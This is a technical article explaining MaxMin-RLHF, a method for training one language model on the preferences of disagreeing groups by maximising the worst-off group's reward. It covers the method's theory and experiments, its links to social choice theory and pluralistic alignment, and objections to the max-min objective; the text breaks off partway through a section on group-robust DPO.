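# MaxMin-RLHF and the debate over pluralistic alignment

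## What MaxMin-RLHF proposes and what its experiments showed

MaxMin-RLHF is a method for training one language model on the preferences of people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a chatbot's answers to what people like. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's judgments and learns one scoring function from them. MaxMin-RLHF sorts people into groups, learns a scoring function for each, and trains the model to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. It is one of several proposals for pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference.

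Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published MaxMin-RLHF at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. The eight authors, with Chakraborty and Jiahao Qiu as joint first authors, came from the University of Maryland, Princeton University, JP Morgan Chase's AI research group and the University of Central Florida. In *The Need for SAFERR AI*, Sutter (2024) reported on a September 2024 lecture by one co-author, Amrit Singh Bedi of Central Florida. Bedi called diversity one of the most challenging issues in alignment, asked how to value a minority group when the majority is bigger, and said that the current single reward model leads to an impossibility result. Sutter's account doesn't mention the max-min remedy, but Bedi's website lists talks on the method at Google DeepMind in New York and at IBM Research.

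### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model and has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples of the task, such as dialogues or summaries, to get a reference model, πref. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores each answer y to a prompt x.

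Fitting it requires an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The chance that y₁ is preferred over the other answer depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The chance is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if y₁'s reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. The developers pick the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

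The last step trains the model again, this time to produce answers that score well. The model in training is the policy, π, which one can think of as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. This KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The best policy for this objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. When β is small, modest differences in reward therefore become near-certainties in the output.

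### What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

Nothing in these steps takes account of who made which comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues write the population's choice probability as a weighted average over groups,

p = Σᵤ η(u) · pᵤ

where pᵤ is the probability that members of group u prefer the first answer and η(u) is the share of the feedback that comes from that group. The usual fitting procedure has its optimum at exactly this average.

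Suppose that 80% of the comparisons come from people who choose answer A over answer B nine times in ten, and 20% from people who do so one time in ten. In the pooled data A wins 74% of the time, so the fitted reward model puts A about 1.05 points ahead. A reward model fitted only to the majority would put A ahead by 2.2 points, and one fitted only to the minority would put B ahead by the same amount. Policy training then widens the gap between A and B. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the best policy gives A about 35,000 times as often as B, so the minority almost never see the answer they usually prefer.

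(With many answers in play, no single set of rewards need reproduce all the averaged probabilities. The fitted reward then follows something closer to a Borda count, a voting rule from social choice theory.)

Lemma 1 of the paper puts a lower limit on how wrong the pooled reward model must be for a given group. It assumes that rewards are linear in some fixed features of the prompt and answer, with feature vectors no longer than D. Write φ for the parameters that fit the whole population and φᵤ for those that fit group u. Then

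‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / 4D

For some other group j, ε is the distance between u's preferences and j's, minus the largest distance between j's preferences and those of any group except u. Distance here is total variation, which for a single choice between two answers is the difference between two groups' probabilities of choosing the first. The lemma holds only when ε is positive, that is, when u is farther from j than any other group is.

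With two groups, ε is the distance between them. The average lies a fraction 1 − η(u) of the way from group u to the other group. In the example above, the groups are 0.8 apart and the minority's share is 0.2, so the average differs from the minority's preference by (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64, the gap between 74% and 10%. Dividing by 4D converts a gap in probabilities into a gap in reward parameters.

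The condition on ε matters. In their first version, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a bound that grew with the group's weighted distance from all the others, which cannot be right in general. If a group's preferences lie midway between those of two equally large and opposite groups, the average matches its preferences exactly, however far away the others are. In the published version, they thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding a bug in the earlier lemma.

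Theorem 1 carries the error over from the reward model to the policy. The "alignment gap" of group u is the shortfall, measured by u's own reward and including the KL penalty, of the pooled policy against the policy one would train for u alone. The theorem has

Gap(u) ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η(u)) / (64 β² L D²)

where λ is an eigenvalue that is large when the features separate different reward functions well, and L bounds how quickly the logarithm of a probability can change with the probability itself.

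The exact size of the theorem's bound is unreliable, because the printed formula lacks a square. The proof in Appendix E shows that the gap is at least a constant times ‖φ − φᵤ‖², then inserts the bound from Lemma 1 without squaring it. Squaring it gives ε²(1 − η(u))² in the numerator. Since neither factor can exceed one, this bound is weaker, with 0.41 in place of 0.64 in the two-group example. The proof also drops the rescaling term from the formula for the best policy. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same policy, so distance between rewards does not by itself guarantee distance between policies.

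Its qualitative conclusion still holds and can be shown more easily. The known form of the best policy implies that the gap for group u equals β · KL(π ‖ πᵤ), where πᵤ is the best policy for that group, so the gap is zero only if π and πᵤ are the same.

"Impossibility" here means only that the single-reward policy is not the best possible policy for a group with distinctive preferences. With two groups, it is not the best for the majority either, though the average misses the majority's preferences by less. The identity holds for any policy, however it was obtained. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can have a zero gap for both. For example, a model cannot answer the same question both in language for a ten-year-old and in language that only a specialist could follow. This limit applies to MaxMin-RLHF too, because it also ends with a single policy. The theorem therefore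 gives a reason to expect compromise but doesn't show which compromise to prefer. To choose one, Chakraborty and colleagues use the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does.

### The two algorithms

The method has to find the groups before it can compare them. Developers rarely know which user belongs to which group of opinion, so Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a general technique for fitting a model when some of the relevant labels are missing. It begins with a chosen number of clusters and one initial reward model for each, and then alternates between two operations:

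1. For every user, compute how probable that user's whole record of choices would be under each of the reward models, by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual choices. Assign the user to the cluster whose reward model makes the record most probable.
2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from the users now in its cluster.

The loop ends when the assignments stop changing. Each user belongs to exactly one cluster. The procedure needs no demographic information, but it requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and someone has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

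Policy training then aims at the max-min objective:

maximise over π: minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

At each iteration, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy and finds the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. If that group then overtakes another, the next update targets whichever group is now lowest. A group's size affects this process only indirectly, because a small group supplies less data for learning its reward model.

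Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the objective with a robot that delivers goods on a small grid. Two groups live in different squares, and each gets a reward only if the robot visits its square. If the robot serves only one group, the minimum reward is zero, so a robot that maximizes the minimum visits both, even when one group's reward for a visit is far larger than the other's. This is an easy case because a single route can pass through both squares.

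They also connect the objective to distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that perform well under the least favourable distribution in some set. An opponent who could reweight the groups to make the policy's average reward as low as possible would put all the weight on the worst-off group. Maximising the minimum reward is therefore the same as maximising the average reward under the worst possible mix of users. This gives even a developer with no interest in egalitarian ethics a reason to consider the objective, because the people who label the data may not resemble the people who later use the model.

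### The experiments

Both experiments date from 2024 and use models that were small even then. In the first, GPT-2 writes film reviews from prompts in the IMDb review collection. One simulated group, which supplies 80% of the preference data, prefers whichever text a sentiment classifier rates as more positive. The other group supplies 20% and prefers whichever text is shorter. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews but did not keep them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

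This test shows the mechanism at work, but the two groups' wishes hardly conflict. Each group is nearly indifferent to what the other wants, and a short, glowing review pleases both. The test shows that pooling can miss a compromise in which the majority gives up almost nothing, but not how the method handles one in which the majority gives up much more.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and set up sharper disagreements. GPT-4 played the annotators, following three pairs of opposing one-sentence instructions. In P1, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. P2 contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and P3 contrasted friendly, humorous answers with unfriendly ones. Each pair supplied 60 training users.

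Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the reward model by varying the ratio of users in P1. With equal numbers, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with an accuracy of 0.668 and the second group's with 0.704. The largest drop came at 2:1, where accuracy for the second group fell to 0.488, slightly below chance. At 10:1 it was 0.42, compared with 0.716 for the majority. This is the clearest evidence in the paper for the averaging diagnosis, and it does not depend on the max-min method.

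With two clusters and two true groups, expectation-maximisation had also placed every user in the correct cluster after the fourth iteration. This was about as easy as separating users can be, because each simulated user followed one of two opposite instructions.

In the final comparison, GPT-4 used each group's instruction to judge the trained models' answers to 50 evaluation prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, where 50% means no improvement on the original.

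| Simulated group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, users 1:1 | Single reward, users 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, elementary level | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1, PhD level | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| P2, concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| P2, informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3, friendly | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3, unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, ordinary RLHF left the minority in each pair worse off than before any preference training, and MaxMin-RLHF did far better for those groups. But this comparison seems to vary the data as well as the method. The paper describes the 60 training users as split equally between the two clusters and reports only one MaxMin result for each pair, so MaxMin-RLHF seems to have been trained only on balanced data. A 10:1 split of 60 users would leave five or six people from whom to learn the minority's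 reward model, and these experiments do not show how well MaxMin-RLHF works with so few.

Against the 1:1 column, which is the like-for-like baseline, MaxMin-RLHF gains 8 points for the PhD-level group and between 0.8 and 2.9 points for the other five. Chakraborty and colleagues reported win-rate gains of more than 16% on average and over 33% for minority groups in the abstract of their first version. The 33% matches the relative increase from 45.08 under the 10:1 baseline to 60.00 in the most favourable of the three pairs. The 16% probably comes from the same comparison, since the average for P1 rises by 17% over that baseline, while the mean rise across all three pairs is about 13%. The PhD-level group's relative gain over the 1:1 baseline is 15%. The ICML abstract omits the 16% and 33% figures.

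Fifty prompts also leave a lot of room for chance. A win rate of 55% over 50 independent judgments has a standard error of about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 69%. (The counts must have varied, since a rate of 57.78 cannot come from exactly 50 judgments; it would fit 26 wins in 45.) Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparisons between them more precise than this suggests, and all six differences from the balanced baseline are in the same direction. Still, most of them are too small to establish much, and the paper gives no error bars. GPT-4 was also both annotator and judge, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4's reading of six short instructions, not the satisfaction of any human group.

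### Later tests of the averaging diagnosis

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) revisited the claim that pooling raters' preferences causes the harm. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. They then compared one reward model fitted to all the data with separate reward models for three clusters found by an algorithm. Using separate models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately well, so even rough sorting seems to have helped.

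The result does not fully fit the diagnosis. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so no group can have outvoted another by size. The experiment does support the broader point that conflicting preferences degrade a shared reward model. The pooled model was also less accurate than guessing, which would score 50%. The reward models were simple logistic regressions with 768 input features, and the pooled one had only about 730 training comparisons, so poor fitting may be part of the problem. Gopinadh and colleagues trained no policy, so they did not test the max-min step.

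*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) has a similar preliminary finding, that separate reward models better matched the preferences of each group of workers, but it again did not test the text a model would then generate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that models mispredict human annotators in the minority even when they capture the majority well. Some newer methods assume this from the start. *PAFO* (2026), for example, treats a reward model trained on everyone's data as a model of the majority, and continues training copies of it on each minority group's comparisons.

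## How it relates to pluralistic alignment and social choice theory

People who agree that pooled training underserves minorities can still want different things from a model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three kinds of pluralistic model in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which appeared at the same conference as MaxMin-RLHF. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the three kinds with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

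- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, so it would set out all three positions. (The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it.)
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If a user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would explain that priority and follow it through.
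- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Over many conversations, it would back broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and the status quo 20%.

A max-min policy guarantees none of these. Suppose each camp has its own reward model, and exemptions are the option that leaves the least satisfied camp best off. The policy may then recommend exemptions every time and never mention the other two positions. The camps' sizes don't enter the objective, so the same policy would be best even if 98% of residents wanted a broad expansion. Training also doesn't reward the model for following a perspective that a user specifies. A max-min policy could still be pluralistic in one of these ways, for instance if every camp's reward model scores a fair survey of the options highly, but that depends on the groups' preferences. Wu and Bodhwani make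 the general point that finding one broadly acceptable answer is different from representing the range of people's views and how common each is.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't guarantee these three properties either, and it may make distributional pluralism worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on opinion surveys and a personality test. In almost every case, fine-tuning moved the model's answers further from the human distribution. For Gemma 7B and Japanese survey respondents, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where zero means identical distributions. The max-min objective has nothing to counteract this shift except the KL penalty, which ordinary RLHF also has. Developers who want one of the three properties probably have to train for it, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does for Overton pluralism.

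### A jury and a welfare function

Max-min does have a place in the roadmap, but under benchmarks. In what Sorensen and colleagues call a jury-pluralistic benchmark, each member i of a chosen "jury" has a function jᵢ(x, y) that gives the utility of answer y to prompt x. A welfare function then combines the jurors' utilities into one score. They give a family of such functions, with a parameter α for how much inequality counts against an answer:

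w_α = [(1/n) Σᵢ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)) for α ≥ 0, α ≠ 1

At α = 0, the function is the plain average of the jury's n utilities. At α = 1, it is their geometric mean, the nth root of their product. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the lowest utility on the jury, which the max-min rule maximizes.

Take two jurors and two answers, one worth 9 to the first juror and 1 to the second, the other worth 4 to both. The equal answer scores 4 whatever α is. The unequal one scores 5 at α = 0, 4 at α = 0.5, 3 at α = 1, 1.8 at α = 2 and 1 in the limit. So one doesn't have to go anywhere near max-min to favour the equal answer here; anything above 0.5 will do. (The formula needs positive utilities, and learned rewards can be negative. The minimum has no such problem.)

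Sorensen and colleagues note that once someone has chosen the jury and the welfare function, the rest is ordinary reward maximisation. MaxMin-RLHF is close to the α = ∞ case with groups as the jurors. Sorensen and colleagues also list limitations of the jury approach. Estimating each juror's utilities precisely may take a lot of data, though grouping people by characteristics such as nationality could help. Majoritarian welfare functions risk a tyranny of the majority, and utilitarian ones can give fanatics too much influence. The approach also assumes that people's utilities are commensurable, but the values they report may not be on the same scale.

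### The voting rule inside RLHF

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who use RLHF have already chosen a way of combining people's preferences without saying so. They call this implicit aggregation opaque or flawed, citing the MaxMin-RLHF paper and three others in support. They conclude that developers should choose the rule openly, using social choice theory, which has studied such rules since the 1950s.

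The choice of voting method can change the winner even when the votes stay the same. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three alternatives: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Under a third method, ranked pairs, B wins.

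Ordinary RLHF comes closest to Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival answer. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score independently of the rest, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers to a prompt exactly by their Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work behind this result, which goes back in part to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

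The proof starts at the best fit, where no small change to any answer's reward can improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each answer's predicted win rate against a random rival must equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate rises with reward along the same curve for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

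This rule favours answers that are acceptable to many people over answers that divide them, and it gives little weight to how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the low-income students badly. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by one unit for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by ten units for each of the other 20%. Average utility goes up by 1.2, but an answer that mentions the grant still loses 80% of the comparisons if people always pick the answer they prefer.

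Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and someone adds B′, a paraphrase that everyone ranks just below B. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each version of B, so its average score is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, so its average is 0.7, and it overtakes A. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the problem matters in practice. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a fix that gives answers in crowded regions less weight in the fitting, but someone then has to decide when two answers count as close.

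MaxMin-RLHF changes how preferences are combined between groups, but it still fits a standard Bradley-Terry reward model to each group, so Borda averaging still happens within groups. Suppose the algorithm sorts the admissions chatbot's users into those who like chatty answers and those who like terse ones, and low-income students make up 20% of each cluster. Both reward models will then rank information about the grant below other content, so a max-min policy will leave it out.

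How much this matters depends on what kind of disagreement remains within the clusters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training still ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer. The problem arises when a subgroup differs systematically on particular answers, as the students who need the grant do.

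Real reward models are not unrestricted either, because one set of parameters has to score every answer, and this can make their rankings worse than Borda's. The survey by Halpern and colleagues includes a theorem that when rewards are linear in fixed features, training can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume linear rewards in their lemma, and a group's own reward model could fail in this way even if its members agreed on everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit. That is true of the rule between groups, but the rule within each group is no more explicit than before.

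Conitzer and colleagues have a proposal that would bring more of it into the open. Developers would train a model ψ(x, f, y) to predict how a person with features f would rate answer y to prompt x. They would then draw a sample of feature vectors f₁, …, f_N that represents everyone the system affects, and reward the policy with

ϱ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

where W is a welfare function that they have chosen and can defend. The average and the minimum are both possible choices. Unlike the groups in MaxMin-RLHF, the people in this formula need not be the ones who labelled the data, so a population that is missing from the annotators can still count, if ψ predicts its ratings well. That is a big "if" for people unlike anyone in the training data.

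Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems instead of one. Each country could train its own, or developers could collect everyone's feedback first and form the groups afterwards. Training a separate policy on each of MaxMin-RLHF's reward models would take little extra technical work and would avoid the limits of a single policy. But Conitzer and colleagues worry that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily. Some institutions also need one system for everybody (their example is the US federal government), and systems with different goals may come into conflict.

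### Compromise or alternation

Both the jury benchmark and the formula of Conitzer and colleagues apply the welfare function to one answer at a time. MaxMin-RLHF averages over prompts and sampled answers, then takes the minimum. The two orders of calculation can favour very different policies.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and there is no KL penalty. A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, B is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, and C is worth 0.4 to both.

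| Policy | Group 1's expected reward | Group 2's expected reward | Minimum of the two | Average of each answer's own minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A or B, half the time each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Scoring each answer by its minimum value across the groups selects C. The MaxMin-RLHF objective instead selects the even mix of A and B, although every answer the mix produces is worthless to one of the groups. If C were worth more than 0.5, both rules would select it.

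Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning know this distinction well. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) calls the order used in MaxMin-RLHF "scalarised expected returns" and recommends it when the result over many runs is what matters. The reverse order, "expected scalarised returns", suits cases where each run matters by itself, such as when a patient is choosing a treatment and a good average across patients wouldn't help them. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give almost the same example as the one above and prefer to score each run separately. They argue that otherwise a policy can count as fair because its average is even, although every run is unfair.

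A policy can alternate between groups without randomness, because the expected reward also averages over prompts. It could side with group 1 on every question about taxes and with group 2 on every question about immigration. Something similar could have happened in the experiments with Tulu2-7B. The published win rates are averages over the whole set of prompts, so a model could have raised both groups' rates by writing for children on half of the prompts and for specialists on the other half.

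There is a respectable case that pluralists should want this compromise. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question, fairness may count against always giving the same answer, since any one answer will leave something out. Sometimes the middle option is also bad. An explanation pitched halfway between a ten-year-old and a specialist may be useless to both, so it seems better to give each of them what they need half of the time.

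One can also defend alternation by asking what each group could secure for itself. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) evaluates a lottery over statements by whether any coalition could do better with its proportional share of the probability. With two equal groups, group 1 could put its half of the probability on A and get 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it gets from C. So C fails this test and the even mix passes.

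But max-min fails the same test when the groups are unequal in size. If group 1 has 90% of the people, its share of the probability would secure it an expected reward of 0.9, and only a 90:10 mix of A and B passes. Distributional pluralism would call for the same mix if everyone in a group gave that group's favourite answer. The max-min policy stays at 50:50 because the rewards alone determine the mix. (If group 1's reward for A were 2 instead of 1, the max-min policy would give A only a third of the time, so the groups' rewards need to be comparable.) Ordinary RLHF errs in the opposite direction. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that when two groups are nearly tied, ordinary RLHF produces only the slightly more popular answer.

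The case for alternation looks even weaker for the user. Someone who asks once gets A or B with equal probability, so half of group 1 gets the answer that only group 2 wanted. Sampling answers this way makes most sense where variety is useful. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models that together match how annotators split on each comparison. They recommend sampling especially for creative work such as stories and images. For advice and policy questions, they suggest showing several answers together or merging them into one statement.

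The model could also ask users what they want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse a chatbot that can question users before it answers, though doing so uses up some of their patience. They find that asking more can reduce the inequality between users with common and uncommon tastes. In this example, the model would need only one question to determine whether to give A or B. Everyone would then get a reward of 1 minus a penalty for having to answer, which beats the even mix as long as the penalty is below 0.5.

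A developer who needs a single policy that doesn't alternate between answers favoring different groups can run ordinary RLHF with each answer's lowest group reward as the reward. Whether to do so depends on the reason for using max-min. If the worry is that the mix of users may differ from the mix of annotators, the right comparison is between the groups' expected rewards, since the mix doesn't change with each answer. If the aim is for every user to get something from each conversation, the developer has to take the minimum for each answer.

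## Objections to training for the worst-off group

The case for max-min training assumes that any gain to the worst-off group outweighs any loss to the others, and that developers can tell which group is worst off. Critics have long disputed the first assumption. The second fails for ordinary reward models unless someone adds information that is missing from the preference comparisons used to train them.

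### The cost to everyone else

Suppose four groups use a chatbot. An unequal policy gives them utilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and a flatter one gives them 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The unequal policy has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.575, but max-min selects the flatter one, so three groups lose 0.3 each and the fourth gains 0.2. Max-min would even rank a policy that gave every group 0.31 above the unequal one.

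The welfare functions of Sorensen and colleagues allow compromises between maximizing the average and maximizing the minimum, with a parameter α that sets how much inequality counts. The unequal policy still scores higher at α = 2, by 0.60 to 0.57, but falls behind at α = 3, by 0.52 to 0.57. A developer who sets α at 3 would choose the more equal policy but still reject one that gives everyone 0.31, which is probably closer to what most people mean by giving priority to the badly off.

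The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case against max-min in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position in it they would hold, would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi replied that they should assume they are equally likely to be anyone, and so choose the highest average utility. He also described two pneumonia patients with only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under max-min, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls maintained that his principle applied to a society's basic institutions, not to a doctor's decisions, but Harsanyi did not think a moral principle should depend on the scale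 of the problem.

MaxMin-RLHF can run into a version of the antibiotic problem. If one group wants answers that the base model can hardly produce, training may raise its reward only slightly, yet every update targets that group for as long as its reward stays lowest. The objective can also penalize changes that help other groups without hurting the lowest one. If a change helps three groups and leaves the minimum where it was, but moves the policy further from the reference model, the KL penalty rises and the objective gets worse. Leximin, a refinement of max-min in social choice theory, would count such gains, but only to break ties, by comparing the second-lowest utility, then the third, and so on. These problems did not appear in the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues, where all six simulated groups did better than under ordinary RLHF with balanced data.

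Some evidence about what people choose supports Rawls. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 participants. Players in a game gathered wood from fields that were rich for some and poor for others, and participants chose whether an AI assistant should follow the principle of raising the group's total harvest or of helping the disadvantaged players. Participants who did not know which field they would get were more likely to choose helping the disadvantaged than those who knew. They were also more likely to stand by their choice once they knew their position. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference in what the two groups chose.

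This supports giving the worst-off priority, but not the absolute priority that max-min gives them. Participants chose between two principles, and someone with α at 1 or 3 could also have voted to help the disadvantaged. The disadvantaged players were also short of something that everyone in the game wanted. But the worst-off group in MaxMin-RLHF is the one whose tastes the chatbot serves least well, and its members may be very well off in other ways, like the simulated users who wanted answers only a PhD student could follow.

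A developer may instead want max-min as a safeguard because the mix of users is unknown. In the four-group example, the flatter policy has the higher average only if the fourth group makes up more than 60% of users. A developer who is confident that the group's share is between 10% and 40% has no reason to use max-min as a safeguard.

### Which group is worst off

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between rewards. Suppose Group 1 rates answer A two points above answer B, so its members choose A 88% of the time, while Group 2 rates B one point above A and chooses B 73% of the time. If each group's less preferred answer has a reward of zero and the KL penalty is ignored, the max-min policy produces A a third of the time, and both groups have an expected reward of 0.67.

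Adding 3 to both of group 2's rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But group 2's reward is then always at least 3 and group 1's is at most 2, so group 1 is always worst off and the max-min policy always gives A. Adding 3 to group 1's rewards instead makes the policy always give B. No amount of comparison data can determine which constants are right, so developers have to choose a zero point on other grounds.

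Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, require every reward function to have the same average under some fixed base policy. Max-min then maximizes the smallest improvement over that policy. Another option is to minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is its shortfall from the policy that would be best for it alone, so any constant added to the group's rewards cancels out. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proposed this approach in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024), where they train a policy for each hidden group of annotators and then combine the policies.

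The three zero points lead to three different policies in the example:

| Zero point | Group 1's rewards for A and B | Group 2's rewards for A and B | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's least preferred answer | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/3 |
| A base policy that gives A and B equally often | 1 and −1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1/2 |
| The group's favourite answer (regret) | 0 and −2 | −1 and 0 | 2/3 |

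Measuring from the least preferred answer favours group 2, which has less at stake. Measuring from the base policy keeps the status quo, since any move would leave one group worse off. Regret favours group 1, which has more to lose. That makes regret the most attractive of the three if the size of a reward difference shows how much people care. But in a Bradley-Terry model, it shows how consistently they choose, so regret solves the problem of the zero point but not the problem of scale. For example, a group whose members all mildly prefer A will have a large reward difference, while a group whose members care a lot but are split will have a small one.

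With the KL penalty included, a group's regret is the alignment gap from Chakraborty and colleagues' Theorem 1, β · KL(π ‖ πᵤ), so its penalised reward is

Vᵤ − β · KL(π ‖ πᵤ)

where πᵤ is the group's own best policy and Vᵤ is the highest value that any policy could achieve for it. If Vᵤ is the same for every group, max-min and min-max regret select the same policy. Otherwise they can differ.

The same normalisation matters for Lemma 4.1 of *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which builds on MaxMin-RLHF. The lemma states that the group with the lowest reward under the max-min policy is the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly over answers. This would let a developer identify the worst-off group from the reward models alone, but the proof drops the term corresponding to Vᵤ, so it works only if Vᵤ is equal across groups.

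Even that is not enough, because a later step replaces the average of −log πᵤ(y) over answers from the max-min policy with its average over answers from πᵤ itself, which is the entropy of πᵤ. The two averages can rank groups differently. Suppose that Vᵤ is equal for three groups, that β is 1 and that the reference model gives A and B equally often. Group 1's best policy gives A 90% of the time, group 2's gives B 90% of the time, and group 3 has no preference. The max-min policy gives each answer half of the time, which is ideal for group 3 and leaves the other two 0.51 below their best. But group 3 has the highest entropy, so by the lemma it would be the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues also use the lemma to estimate how much data max-min training needs, so that estimate has the same weakness.

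### Group-robust DPO

One way to avoid the arbitrary constants is to do without separate reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It uses the known form of the best policy to write the reward as β · log(π/πref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one compares two answers. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, turn this into a worst-case method. For each group g, let

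L_g(π) = −E[log σ(β · h)]

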